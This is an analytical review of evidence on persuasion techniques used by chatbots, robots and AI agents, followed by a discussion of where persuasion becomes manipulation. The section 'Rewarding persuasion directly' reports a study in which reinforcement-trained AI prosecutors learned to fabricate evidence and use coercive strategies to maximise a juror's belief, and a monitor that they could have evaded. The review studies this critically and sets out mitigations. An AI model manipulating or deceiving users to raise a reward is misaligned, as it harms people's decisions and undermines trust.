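| Commitment and consistency | Meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door and the low-ball | .10 to .15 for foot-in-the-door with good causes; .21 for the low-ball, uncorrected for bias | Moderate for good causes, low for sales |
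| Reciprocity | The Cologne replication and 2025 review of door-in-the-face; gifts sent by post | .14 for saying yes and .08 for following through; .03 to .11 for larger gifts | Moderate |
| Social proof | Seven towel studies and the bias-corrected reviews | About .06 for towels; near zero in the corrected reviews | Low |
| Authority | Milgram's experiments and Burger's partial replication | About .42 for orders given in person; unknown for credentials | High for orders in person, low for credentials |
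| Liking | The shared-birthday experiment | .28, from one small experiment | Low |
| Scarcity | Retailers' online experiments | 2.9% more revenue per visitor | Moderate |
| Unity | The football-shirt experiments and cooperation games | About .16 for cooperation; unknown for requests | Low |

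## Whether the techniques work when a machine asks

In most experiments so far, a person made the request, and some explanations of the techniques depend on that. People can feel guilty about refusing, or obliged to return a concession, only if there is somebody to feel guilty or obliged towards. The self-perception explanation of foot-in-the-door doesn't require another person, because users can draw conclusions about themselves from tapping a thumbs-up whether a person or a program asked them to. So if people don't treat machines as social partners, foot-in-the-door should lose less of its effect than door-in-the-face or a free gift when a chatbot makes the request.

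### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know that computers have no feelings. This hypothesis is known as "computers are social actors". In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) claim that everyone does this and that thinking about it doesn't make it stop.

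*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) summarises their evolutionary argument. For most of human history, only living things behaved socially, and most of those were people. The brain therefore did not evolve a separate reaction to praise or help from a lifeless object, and the few decades since computers appeared are too short a time for it to evolve one.

To test the hypothesis, the Stanford researchers took experiments from social psychology and replaced one of the people with a computer. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested the norm of reciprocity this way. In the experiment, 76 people used a computer that appeared to search the web and gave them either very useful or mediocre information. Each person could then help a computer by comparing colours on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human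 vision. Half did this at the same computer as before and half at an identical one.

Among people who received useful information, those who stayed at the same computer did 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved did 5.9. Both groups received the same help, so a good mood alone cannot explain the gap. The convenience of staying doesn't explain it well either, because among people who received mediocre information, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

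The size of the effect is less certain. The published t of 14.60 would put the two groups almost five standard deviations apart, which is hard to believe with 19 people in each. The significance levels in the same table make more sense if 14.60 is the square of t. The gap would then be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still very large.

Consideration for whoever wrote the program probably doesn't explain these people's behaviour, because the identical computer presumably ran the same program, yet their courtesy depended on where they sat. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human computer interaction*, also gave everyone the same interaction, but told some people that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people don't see the computer merely as a stand-in for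 its programmers.

People may still treat computers less well than they treat each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told some participants that their interviewer was human and others that it was a computer. Those who thought it was human made more visible efforts to engage or appease it. But a designer doesn't need people to treat a chatbot as well as they would a person, because some people may act on even a weak sense of obligation to it.

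### Later attempts to find the same effects

*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) repeated parts of Fogg's work, this time with psychology students in Utah. A computer helped the students rank items for surviving in a desert. In one version it appeared to search a large database for 22 seconds and returned relevant facts. In the other it gave up after two seconds and returned useless ones. It then asked the students, as a favour, to rank colours by brightness as many times as they liked. Students did no more of these rankings for the helpful computer than for the unhelpful one.

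This result is weaker evidence against the original study than it looks. The number of favours varied widely, with an average of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 11.5. If the true effect were five extra favours for the helpful computer, as in 1997, an experiment with groups of 24 and 30 students would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Gerritsen and colleagues also excluded seven students who did far more favours than the rest. If most of those seven had used the helpful computer, excluding them would have hidden the effect.

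The clearest failure concerns politeness. In a study published in 1994 by Nass and colleagues, students worked through a computer tutorial, after which the computer praised its own teaching. Students who rated it on the same computer gave it higher ratings (5.6 on the study's index) than students who used an identical computer in another room (4.5), much as people are kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks them in person. The gap was about 1.6 standard deviations, with ten students in each group.

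Heyselaar repeated the procedure in 2022 with 132 participants in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. The 95% interval for the difference extends roughly a third of a standard deviation either side of zero, so a small effect is still possible, but not one close to the size of the original. Leichtmann and Nitsch had also failed, in a 2020 study with a robot, to reproduce the politeness effect that Nass, Moon and Carney reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999).

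Heyselaar thinks that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. A computer that gave praise was new in the early 1990s but familiar by 2022. If so, people will stop responding socially to chatbots as they get used to them. But this explanation depends on the 1994 effect being real, and with ten people per group it may have been largely due to chance. Heyselaar also classifies the technology in earlier studies as new or familiar after the results were known. A lost robot that people helped in 2016 counts as new, while a text chatbot that got no social response in 2003 counts as familiar, although few people can have been used to chatbots then.

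Heyselaar raises another possibility, that participants may have been polite on both computers because people now assume all computers share data. The scores fit this fairly well, since 5.7 is close to the polite group's score in 1994. But comparing scores across three decades and two countries is risky.

*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) proposes that people learn separate scripts for dealing with machines instead of borrowing the ones they use with each other. That seems likely for anyone who talks to chatbots daily. If so, results from human askers, or from the desktop computers of 1997, are a poor guide to how the same person will respond to a chatbot now, and researchers need to test the techniques with chatbots.

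### A banking chatbot asks for feedback

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the foot-in-the-door technique with a chatbot. Their experiment predates current language models. The chatbot ran on IBM's Watson Assistant, which identified what a user wanted and then chose a suitable answer.

German participants, recruited through Facebook groups, played customers who wanted to know whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked them to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. In the foot-in-the-door groups, it first asked for a rating of one to five stars. In half of the groups, the chatbot also gave human-like cues by calling itself Alex, saying "I", making small talk and responding to the user's mood. The final sample was 153 people.

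| Version of the chatbot | Agreed to the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Plain, questionnaire only | 63% |
| Plain, star rating first | 77% |
| Human-like, questionnaire only | 84% |
| Human-like, star rating first | 95% |

Taken at face value, the rating raised compliance by 14 points with the plain chatbot, an r of about .15, which is close to the average for human askers. In Chartrand and colleagues' study, compliance fell when the same person made the second request immediately after the first, but there is no sign of that here. The rating helped about as much whether or not people felt in contact with something human. Adam and colleagues take this as a sign that it works through people's wish to be consistent with themselves. This fits the idea that foot-in-the-door doesn't need a social partner, though 153 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

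All of these figures are for verbal compliance. The conversation ended once the user clicked yes or no, so nobody found out how many would have finished the questionnaire. *A Matter of Height*, a 2025 robot study, used a more demanding measure. After the experiment was supposedly over, a robot rolled into the room with a tablet that invited people to fill in a 300-question form, and the outcome was the number of questions they volunteered to answer.

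### The people who refused the rating

A more serious problem is that Adam and colleagues removed from their sample 22 people who had declined to give a star rating. They were following earlier foot-in-the-door studies, but Freedman and Fraser had kept people who refused the first request.

A hypothetical example shows how the removal can affect the results. Suppose each group has 100 people and the first request has no effect. In each group, 60 people would grant the target request with or without the first request. Another 20 dislike requests in general and would refuse both the small first request and the target. The remaining 20 would grant the small request but refuse the target.

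In both the control group and the foot-in-the-door group, 60 of 100 people agree to the large request. But if the researchers drop the 20 people in the foot-in-the-door group who refused the small request, that group's rate becomes 60 of 80, or 75%. The technique now seems to add 15 percentage points, all of them produced by the exclusion. The control group also contains 20 people who would have refused the small request, but the researchers can't identify and remove them because nobody in that group received it.

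This shows that the chatbot result may be biased, but it doesn't show that the true effect was zero. The size of the bias depends on how many of the 22 people would have agreed to the questionnaire. These 22 were among the 179 people who finished and passed the checks. If about half of the 179 were in the foot-in-the-door groups, the 22 made up roughly a quarter of those groups. Counting all of them as refusals would cut compliance there from about 86% to about 65%, compared with about 74% in the groups that heard only the target request. About eight of the 22 would have had to agree for the technique to match that 74%.

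Some people who refused to give a star rating might have thought it pointless but still been willing to explain a complaint at length. However, none of the women who refused to answer Freedman and Fraser's questions about soap later agreed to the household search. The star-rating experiment therefore gives little idea of whether the rating helped.

Adam and colleagues also excluded 97 people, nearly a third of those who started, for failing a check. Participants had to say whether the chatbot had given its name or asked how they were, and whether it had asked for feedback twice. Anyone who hadn't noticed the technique was therefore likely to be left out of the analysis, although a company's sales would include customers like them.

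Removing refusers doesn't affect the comparison between the plain and human-like chatbots that asked only for the questionnaire (63% against 84%), but that comparison has another weakness, because the request changed along with the personality. The human-like chatbot asked for feedback to improve itself, while the plain one asked for feedback to improve the quality of the interaction.

### Robots that ask for favours

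Lee and Liang (2019) tested foot-in-the-door with a robot making the requests. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect as strong and independent of how credible the robot seemed or how well it performed. That again fits an explanation based on self-perception, in which the asker matters little. Boos, Schauer and colleagues (2024), in *(Un-)persuasive robots*, ran three experiments on whether human-like cues change the effect when a robot uses the technique. If the self-perception explanation is right, such cues shouldn't matter much.

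Büttner and colleagues tested door-in-the-face with a robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. The robot asked 53 passers-by to spend two hours a week for two years introducing international students to German culture. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. A control group of 49 heard only the smaller request.

A larger share of people accepted the extreme request than in the experiments where humans asked. Thirteen of the 53 people (24.5%) agreed to two years of weekly volunteering, compared with between 0% and 8% in the Arizona experiments and fewer than 5% in Cologne. Another nine accepted the single event, so 41.5% granted one request or the other, which was not significantly different from the 51.0% in the control group.

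Earlier door-in-the-face studies excluded people who accepted the extreme request. Here, that means dropping 13 people who agreed to two years and would probably also have agreed to two hours. This removes the most willing participants from one group only, the reverse of what happened in the banking study, and makes the technique seem to backfire badly, with 9 of 40 people (22.5%) agreeing, against 51.0% in the other group. Büttner and colleagues recognise this problem and don't claim that the technique backfires.

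With everyone counted, the 95% interval for the robot's effect in Goslar runs from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 10. Counted the same way, the technique added 29 points in Cologne. A gain that large is therefore very unlikely in Goslar, but a modest one remains plausible.

It is less clear that the robot was the reason. The experiment had no human asker for comparison, so the town, the cause people were asked to help or the wording could also explain the difference. The robot told people to answer yes if they could see themselves helping "in principle", with the date to be settled later, so agreeing committed them to little. People who have stopped to chat with a robot in the street may also not take its requests very seriously. A quarter of people did not refuse the first request, and door-in-the-face depends on that refusal.

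Other robot experiments on reciprocity have had mixed results. Büttner and colleagues describe one by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people played bargaining and cooperation games with a robot and with a human. They preferred to cooperate with the human, but their reciprocity did not differ significantly between the two. In another experiment, a robot playing rock-paper-scissors asked for a small favour, either for nothing or in return for extra money. The robot later got less help with a second task if it had offered money. People may have taken the offer for a bribe or a malfunction, and either interpretation would be bad for a company whose chatbot offers discounts for no obvious reason.

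### Email addresses and a second AI agent

Adam and Benlian's *From web forms to chatbots* tested reciprocity in a field experiment with 386 real users. It examined whether a website could get more email addresses by asking conversationally, and by first giving users information meant to make them want to give something back. Both changes increased disclosure, and a follow-up online experiment with 182 people supported the result.

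This is stronger evidence than a click on "yes" in a role-play, because users handed over an email address. But it isn't clear why they did. As with the online bank's sign-up form, they may have started without knowing what they would be asked for. They may also have found the information useful and wanted to hear more from the company, which would be self-interest rather than a feeling of obligation.

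Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a form of social proof with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. They recruited 480 people in Japan for a text chat in which an AI agent argued for healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second agent, Yuu, was also a target of the persuasion. Yuu began sceptical and either was persuaded in the third of five turns or stayed sceptical throughout. In two groups, Yuu and the participant had a friendly chat beforehand.

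The outcome was the change in people's answers about their eating habits, on a five-point scale. The figures below are differences from the group whose Yuu never agreed.

| Second agent | Extra change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then came round | +0.63 |
| No second agent | +0.36 |
| Came round, no chat first | +0.20 |
| Chatted first, never agreed | 0 |

The title claims more than these figures support. A Yuu that was eventually persuaded did better than one that stayed unpersuaded, at least after a friendly chat. But it did not do significantly better than having no second agent, and without the chat it did slightly worse. The experiment mostly shows that a stubborn companion puts people off. A company thinking of adding an enthusiastic fellow customer to its sales chat would need that version to do better than one with no companion, and there is no good evidence here that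 it would.

The outcome was also self-reported. Before the chat, participants said how they ate, and afterwards they said how they would like to eat. They had also practised judging whether Yuu had been persuaded, which may have revealed the experiment's purpose.

Groups of robots have not been reliably persuasive either. Sasaki and Inaba describe one experiment in which people did not conform to robots that gave wrong answers and another in which they did. In a third, children conformed and adults tended to resist. *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024) reports that its 73 participants were more receptive to a single robot than to a group. Social proof is supposed to work because people look to what others like them have chosen, and it isn't obvious why a second machine's choice would matter to them.

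### Making the machine more human-like

If obligation, liking and guilt need a social partner, designers might try to supply one by making the machine seem more human. In the banking experiment, this raised compliance by 21 points, more than the star rating did. Adam and colleagues attribute the gain to social presence, the sense of being in contact with a person. But they measured social presence after people had answered the request, so agreeing to help may have led people to rate the chatbot more warmly.

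The advantage may also be shrinking. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a conversational human tone still increased social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. Heyselaar's novelty explanation predicts this, although replications often find smaller effects for other reasons.

The advantage of seeming human can become a drawback in sales. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments in which human-like sales robots seemed less sincere, which affected customers' attitudes and behaviour. The proposed reason is that a salesclerk with more social presence reminds customers of what they know about salespeople and their motives.

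The two findings are compatible because the banking chatbot asked for feedback and wasn't selling anything. Giving the travel chatbot a name and some small talk might well get more thumbs-ups but then make the subscription offer sound like a sales pitch. A designer who tested the friendly version only by counting thumbs-ups would miss the second effect.

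## How designers build the principles into AI systems

*Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) set out a framework for designing machines that persuade, a year after the experiment in which people returned a computer's favours. Fogg defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change people's attitudes or behaviour. Because machines have no intentions, the intent must come from the designer, someone who gives the technology to another person, or the user. For example, people who buy a calorie counter to eat less are using it to persuade themselves.

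A computer can persuade as a tool, like a heart rate monitor that sounds an alarm when a runner slows down too much. It can also persuade as a medium, like a museum exhibit that lets visitors see how sexual choices affect the risk of HIV, or as a social actor, like a cartoon character that praises children for eating fruit. These early systems treated all users much the same. Later designers tried to pick the best principle for each user, and then gave conversational agents lists of strategies. Most recently, designers have trained models to persuade without specifying how.

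### Persuasion profiles

A persuasion profile is a set of estimates of how well each principle works on an individual user. To build one, a system must be able to recognise the user each time, make the same request in several ways, and detect whether the user complied, according to *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012).

Designers can estimate a person's susceptibility to each principle from questionnaires or from behaviour, a distinction that *Personalizing persuasive technologies* draws. *Adaptive persuasive systems* introduced a questionnaire called the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale and used it to tailor text messages meant to reduce snacking. A questionnaire provides a profile before the system sends its first message, but people may be wrong about what persuades them.

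Kaptein and van Halteren explain the behavioural method with a screen that asks visitors to use a revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door next to it. A camera recognises each visitor and records which door they take. For a new visitor, the system can only go by how well each message has worked on other people. As the same visitor returns, it combines that with their own record:

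estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here n is the number of times this visitor has seen the message, k is the number of times they complied, μ is the success rate expected from other people's responses, and M is the weight given to μ, measured in observations. Suppose an appeal to authority works on 70% of visitors, and the system gives that rate the weight of ten observations. If a visitor has complied 3 times out of 10, their estimated success rate is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50%.

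Kaptein and van Halteren's system draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates for each message and sends the message with the highest draw. A message with little evidence has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being sent. If the system always sent the message with the highest estimate, it could settle on a less effective one after a few lucky results.

One study tested Cialdini's principles in email reminders to 1,129 users of an activity monitor. Users got a reminder if they had not uploaded their data for three days, and another after six. The email was either plain or had an extra sentence that used authority, scarcity or social proof. A reminder counted as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

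| Reminders the user received | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Always authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| A random mixture | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Chosen using the user's profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

Success and dropout rates did not differ significantly across the four groups. Before the trial, 80 people had rated the authority emails as the most motivating and the plain email as the least, so a designer who relied on those ratings would have seen no significant improvement in either rate.

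The evidence for profiles is that reminders lost their effect more slowly in the profile group than in the groups that got only plain or only authority emails. But the difference between the profile group and the group that got a random mixture was not significant. The advantage could therefore come from variety, because people tire of receiving the same email repeatedly. If so, a company could get the same benefit by rotating its messages, without profiling anyone.

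The profiles were also based on very little data. Users in that group received an average of 9.4 reminders, or two or three of each kind. Someone who responds to a quarter of all reminders, regardless of the principle used, has a 56% chance of ignoring any two in a row. With the starting values used in the trial, two ignored authority emails would cut the estimate for authority from 52% to about 22%. The system would therefore often underrate a principle that worked as well on that user as any other.

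People seem to differ in what persuades them. Kaptein and van Halteren's model fitted the data better when it allowed for such differences, and they cite earlier work by Kaptein and Eckles in which appeals to authority could reduce compliance for up to 35% of people. But identifying these people requires many responses from each one, and a travel chatbot would get few informative responses. If users accept 2% of subscription offers, about four in five will refuse ten offers in a row, and their profiles will contain almost no information about which principle would have worked.

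### The PersuasionForGood conversations

Unlike an email reminder, which has room for one persuasive sentence, a chatbot has to decide what to say at every turn. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi et al., 2019) studied how people do this, using 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers randomly chose one person in each pair to be the persuader, gave them tips on strategy, and asked them to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The listener knew only that the conversation would be about a charity.

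Afterwards, both people privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to their full payment for the task, and 54% of the listeners gave something. Four research assistants labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations, using ten strategies. Seven were appeals, for example to logic, emotion or the charity's credibility, and three were kinds of question, such as asking whether the listener had heard of the charity.

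The PersuasionForGood collection pairs labelled persuasion strategies with decisions about real money, and anyone can download it. It also includes participants' answers to questionnaires about personality and values, which later researchers have used to simulate users. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels, and it identified the strategy correctly in 74.8% of sentences. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) describes a chatbot that used the same ten strategies to ask people for donations. All this has made the collection a standard resource for training and testing persuasive agents, although the strategies have limited power to predict who donates, according to *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026).

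Foot-in-the-door is the only sequential technique among the ten strategies, and Wang and colleagues apply the label loosely. Their examples include sentences that only say that even a small donation helps. A system that learns from these labels may learn to ask for a small donation without later asking for a larger one.

A listener's agreement to donate can also be misleading. In the labelled conversations, 236 listeners agreed, but 88 of them gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised.

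### A strategy-based agent, step by step

*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that chooses from an explicit list of strategies. The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and needs only a prompt, with no extra training.

Nozue and colleagues began by using several language models to expand the ten PersuasionForGood strategies to 31. The additions include door-in-the-face, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and time pressure.

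At each turn, the model receives the list and the conversation so far. It writes a short analysis, including what the user seems to think, and names the strategy that fits best. It then writes one persuasive sentence using that strategy. For example, if a user said they had never heard of the charity, the model might choose a credibility appeal and mention the charity's record. Each turn costs about half a cent.

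The last step is to score the conversation. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user, with an age, income, religion and personality taken from a real PersuasionForGood participant. Nozue and colleagues also gave this simulated user one of five starting attitudes, from very keen to explicitly unwilling. After each turn, a smaller model judged ten times whether the user would now donate. If most of the ten judgements were "donate", the conversation ended and counted as a success. Otherwise it continued, up to a limit of ten turns.

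They ran 300 conversations with each version of the agent, first in Japanese and then in English.

| What the agent received | Success in Japanese | Success in English |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies | 55.3% | 43.7% |
| The 10 original strategies, names only | 76.0% | 51.3% |
| The 10 original strategies, with descriptions | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| The 31 strategies, names only | 83.0% | 51.0% |
| The 31 strategies, with descriptions | 83.3% | 60.3% |

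The agent with the full list did best in both languages. In Japanese, it persuaded half of the simulated users who were explicitly unwilling at first, compared with 8% for the agent without strategies. But the agent without strategies had to answer immediately, while the others analysed the conversation first, so some of this gap may come from the analysis and not the strategies.

The gain from expanding the list of 10 strategies to 31 is also poor evidence that the principles Nozue and colleagues added work. In the Japanese conversations, the best agent used the original ten strategies in about 88% of its messages. It almost never chose reciprocity or door-in-the-face, and it used social proof in 0.4% of its messages. The longer list may have helped mainly by changing how the model used the old strategies.

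Foot-in-the-door made up 24% of that agent's messages, but the scoring prevented the agent from completing the technique. A user who agreed to give a dollar counted as a success, which ended the conversation before the agent could ask for a larger amount, so the experiment tested the effect of asking for very little.

Two human annotators judged the agent with the full list better than the one with ten strategies in 72.5% of cases and worse in 18.7%, though their agreement with each other was only fair. They also complained that the full-list agent repeated itself and pushed suggestions with little regard for the user's point of view. In one failed conversation, a simulated user said they were being careful with money and couldn't consider donating. The agent later asked them to imagine their dollar bringing hope to a child in a war zone. The simulated user kept answering, but a real person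 might have left by then.

The advantage was smaller in a test on 1,000 scenarios from many areas of life, where another model compared single replies. The agent with 31 strategies was rated better in 35.1% of cases and the agent with ten in 25.7%, and the rest were ties. On the opening turn, the agent with 31 strategies lost about twice as often as it won, partly because it asked questions even when it already had the answer.

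Real users will probably be harder to persuade than simulated ones. A simulated user has no money to lose and never has to keep its promise, so the success rate measures only verbal compliance. In the labelled PersuasionForGood conversations, more than a third of the real people who agreed to donate gave nothing.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

A designer can also leave out the list of principles and reward a model for persuading people by any means. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, gets a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

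Two small open models from the Qwen3 family played the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to spot. A larger model played the juror and stated a probability of guilt after each of three speeches. The score was

r = μ₃ - μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and f rewards correct formatting. The prompt recommended no particular strategy, and it told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

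Wei and colleagues then checked the speeches for 42 strategies, classing 31 as aligned (acceptable) and 11 as misaligned. Their list of 31 differs from the one Nozue and colleagues used. The aligned strategies include foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, social proof, compliments, favours, scarcity, time pressure, and appeals to guilt and fear, so the classification depends on what one counts as manipulation. They also include "reciprocity", but here the term means adapting to the other person's arguments and style.

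Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive: threats, social punishment, discouragement, making the listener dependent, impersonating an authority, misstating the rules of the decision, and telling the listener what to believe.

Training made the models much more persuasive. Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt from 10% to about 59% on average, and the larger one raised it to about 47%. After training, both raised it to about 96%. The number of different misaligned strategies per case also rose by more than 25%, and the number of fabricated claims more than quadrupled. In one theft case, the smaller model cited a pub's surveillance video, which could not have existed because the latest of these trials took place in 1913.

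The smaller model gave false information in 73% of cases after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training with a stubborn one. Both models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on: persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice.

To see which strategies the score rewarded, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations from the models, adjusting for differences between cases and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final probability of guilt. Some aligned strategies, such as logical appeals, were also associated with higher probabilities. The models could therefore have improved their scores honestly, but the score did not reward honest methods over dishonest ones.

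The experiment made lying unusually effective, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Real users can doubt a claim or look it up, so fabrication may help a chatbot less. It could still work when users have no easy way to check, for example when the travel chatbot says a fare will go up tonight.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, the models made more mistakes the longer they had trained. They also did worse when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately.

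### Reducing the drift towards deception

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the models persuasive without the misaligned strategies.

| Measure | Reduction in misaligned strategies per case |
|---|---|
| A prompt listing allowed and forbidden strategies | 6% to 14% before reinforcement learning, fading during it |
| The same prompt, plus practice on clean examples | 16% to 45% before reinforcement learning, fading during it |
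| The same prompt, plus a penalty in the score | 55% to 57% after reinforcement learning |
| The prompt, the penalty and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 60% to 72% after reinforcement learning |
| Training to recognise fabricated claims | Almost none |

The prompt alone had a weak effect because the score still rewarded the strategies it prohibited. In some cases, a model identified the prohibited strategies in its reasoning but used them in its speech anyway. Models that learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

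The penalty worked better because it changed the score, but it limited how persuasive the models became. With the penalty, the average change in the juror's belief grew by 26% to 49%, depending on the model and whether it had been trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples. Without it, the change grew by 76% for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one.

The penalty also left some room for deception. It took 0.3 off the score for each misaligned strategy in a case, so a strategy still improved the score if it raised the juror's final probability by more than 30 percentage points. It counted each strategy only once per case, so a prosecutor who had already invented one witness could invent a second without losing more points. This may be one reason the penalty reduced distortion less than it reduced coercion.

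The same model detected misaligned strategies for the penalty and measured the results, so the prosecutors could have learned to evade detection without becoming more honest. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 conversations, including some from models trained with the penalty. That is reassuring, but the sample is small and the reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own.

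If the travel company trained its chatbot this way, it would have to decide what to score. Payments are a better measure than promises, but the chatbot could still sell subscriptions by inventing a deadline. Subtracting refunds and early cancellations would penalize the lies that customers discover. To catch the others, the company would have to check the chatbot's claims against actual fares and deadlines, much as Wei and colleagues checked each speech against the evidence.

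## When using a principle counts as manipulation

A chatbot can use Cialdini's principles without ever lying. The principles describe what gets people to say yes, so they don't help anyone decide whether the chatbot is treating people fairly when it uses them.

Suppose the travel chatbot tells one user that a Lisbon hotel has only two rooms left at €120, which is true, and tells another user the same thing about a hotel that has 40. The first user has learned something relevant to the decision, since they could lose the room by waiting, while the second has no real reason to hurry. Both messages use scarcity, and if both users believe them, they should be about equally effective at getting bookings. An auditor therefore couldn't tell them apart by counting bookings in an experiment or reading the conversations, and would have to check the hotels' booking records.

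Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. The false message is therefore manipulative. The true one gives the user a good reason to decide soon, though not a reason to want the room. The strategy list that Wei and colleagues used gives the same result, since it allows scarcity but not false information. Cases are harder to judge when everything the chatbot says is true.

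### Cialdini's test

Cialdini's own rule allows people to point to a principle when it is really present. In remarks reported by Medical Xpress (2017), he advised marketers to ask whether a principle is inherent in the situation or whether they would have to manufacture it, and he called people who bring in a false one smugglers of influence. He repeats the advice in 97th Floor's *What Most Marketers Get Wrong About Influence* (2026), where he says that pointing to a principle that is truly present doesn't fool or coerce anyone.

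He also argues that honesty is more effective. In a large training programme he described to 97th Floor, a marketing agency, managers got better results when the principle they used truly applied. This is plausible for managers, because colleagues who see them every day will eventually notice a lie. It is less plausible for a travel site, because someone who books once will probably never find out how many rooms were left. The test therefore has to be an ethical rule, whether or not following it is good for business.

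It works for the two hotels but is less clear when the seller controls the supply. Suppose the company has 40 rooms to sell and releases them two at a time. "Two rooms left" is then true of what the user can book today, but the company created the shortage. Cialdini's 2026 wording, which requires scarcity to be truly present, seems to allow the message, while his 2017 wording seems to forbid it.

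A chatbot can also mislead with a true figure by leaving out context. If it tells a user that a hotel has only two rooms left, but not that the hotel next door has 40 similar rooms at the same price, the user may rush to book for no good reason. The chatbot still passes the test because the scarcity is real.

The test is harder to apply to gifts. Cialdini told 97th Floor about a study at McDonald's restaurants in Colombia and Brazil, where for a week every child got a balloon. Half of the families received it on the way in and half on the way out, and those who received it on the way in spent 25% more on food. The balloon was a real gift and presumably a welcome one, but families owed the restaurant nothing until it gave them the balloon, and giving it on arrival raised spending. The test rules this out if it forbids manufacturing a principle, but if it only requires the gift to be real,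 any company can make reciprocity "truly present" by giving away something as small as a balloon.

UX Tigers, a site about interface design, instead considers whether the gift and the expected return are in proportion. It objects to trinkets glued to donation letters, and to pop-ups that "give" people a discount but require an email address to unlock it. This test helps in some cases, but proportion is hard to judge when the customer gets something for the money, as when the families who spent 25% more also got more food.

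A small request is even harder to judge when it is sincere but also meant to make a later request more likely to succeed. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (2007), Cialdini explains that residents who had signed a petition in favour of a local centre felt compelled to support it again later because signing had been active, public and voluntary, which makes a commitment stronger. A charity might want signatures and deliver them to the city council, but not have bothered with a petition if signers weren't also more likely to give money. It lied to nobody and forced nobody to sign, so it passes on both counts. But the signers did not know that the petition was also meant to increase donations, and some of them might have refused if they had.

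One way to improve the test would be to ask whether people would still be influenced if they knew the purpose. The true stock figure would still give users a reason to hurry if they knew the company displayed it to get bookings, but the petition might stop working. This test is also incomplete, since most parents can guess why a restaurant gives out balloons and may spend more anyway. But it does take into account what the asker is hiding about their plans, while Cialdini's test covers only the facts of the situation.

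### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, give a more detailed account in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They define persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation.

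Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A chatbot's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

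The third condition is especially important for Cialdini's principles because most of them describe shortcuts. Following an expert's advice, for example, saves people from working everything out for themselves. Under the third condition, a chatbot that accurately quotes a doctor manipulates its users only if the quotation leaves them less able to decide well. Without that condition, the quotation would count as manipulation simply because it uses a shortcut.

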